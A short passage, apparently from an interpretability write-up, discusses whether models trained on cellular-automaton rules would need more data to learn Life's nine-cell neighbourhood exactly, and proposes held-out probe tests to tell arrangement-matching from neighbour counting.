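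No one has reported the same tests for Life's neighbourhood. Moving from five cells to nine raises the number of cells to gather from 8 to 12 and the number of possible neighbourhoods from 32 to 512. Seven transitions on a 6×6 board provide only 252 examples, so an exact-match circuit would require larger boards or a longer series of them to find every neighbourhood it might need. A model trained only on count-based rules could match neighbour counts instead of arrangements. To detect this, researchers could show such a model some arrangements of three live neighbours and test it on others, using the same probes and masks.
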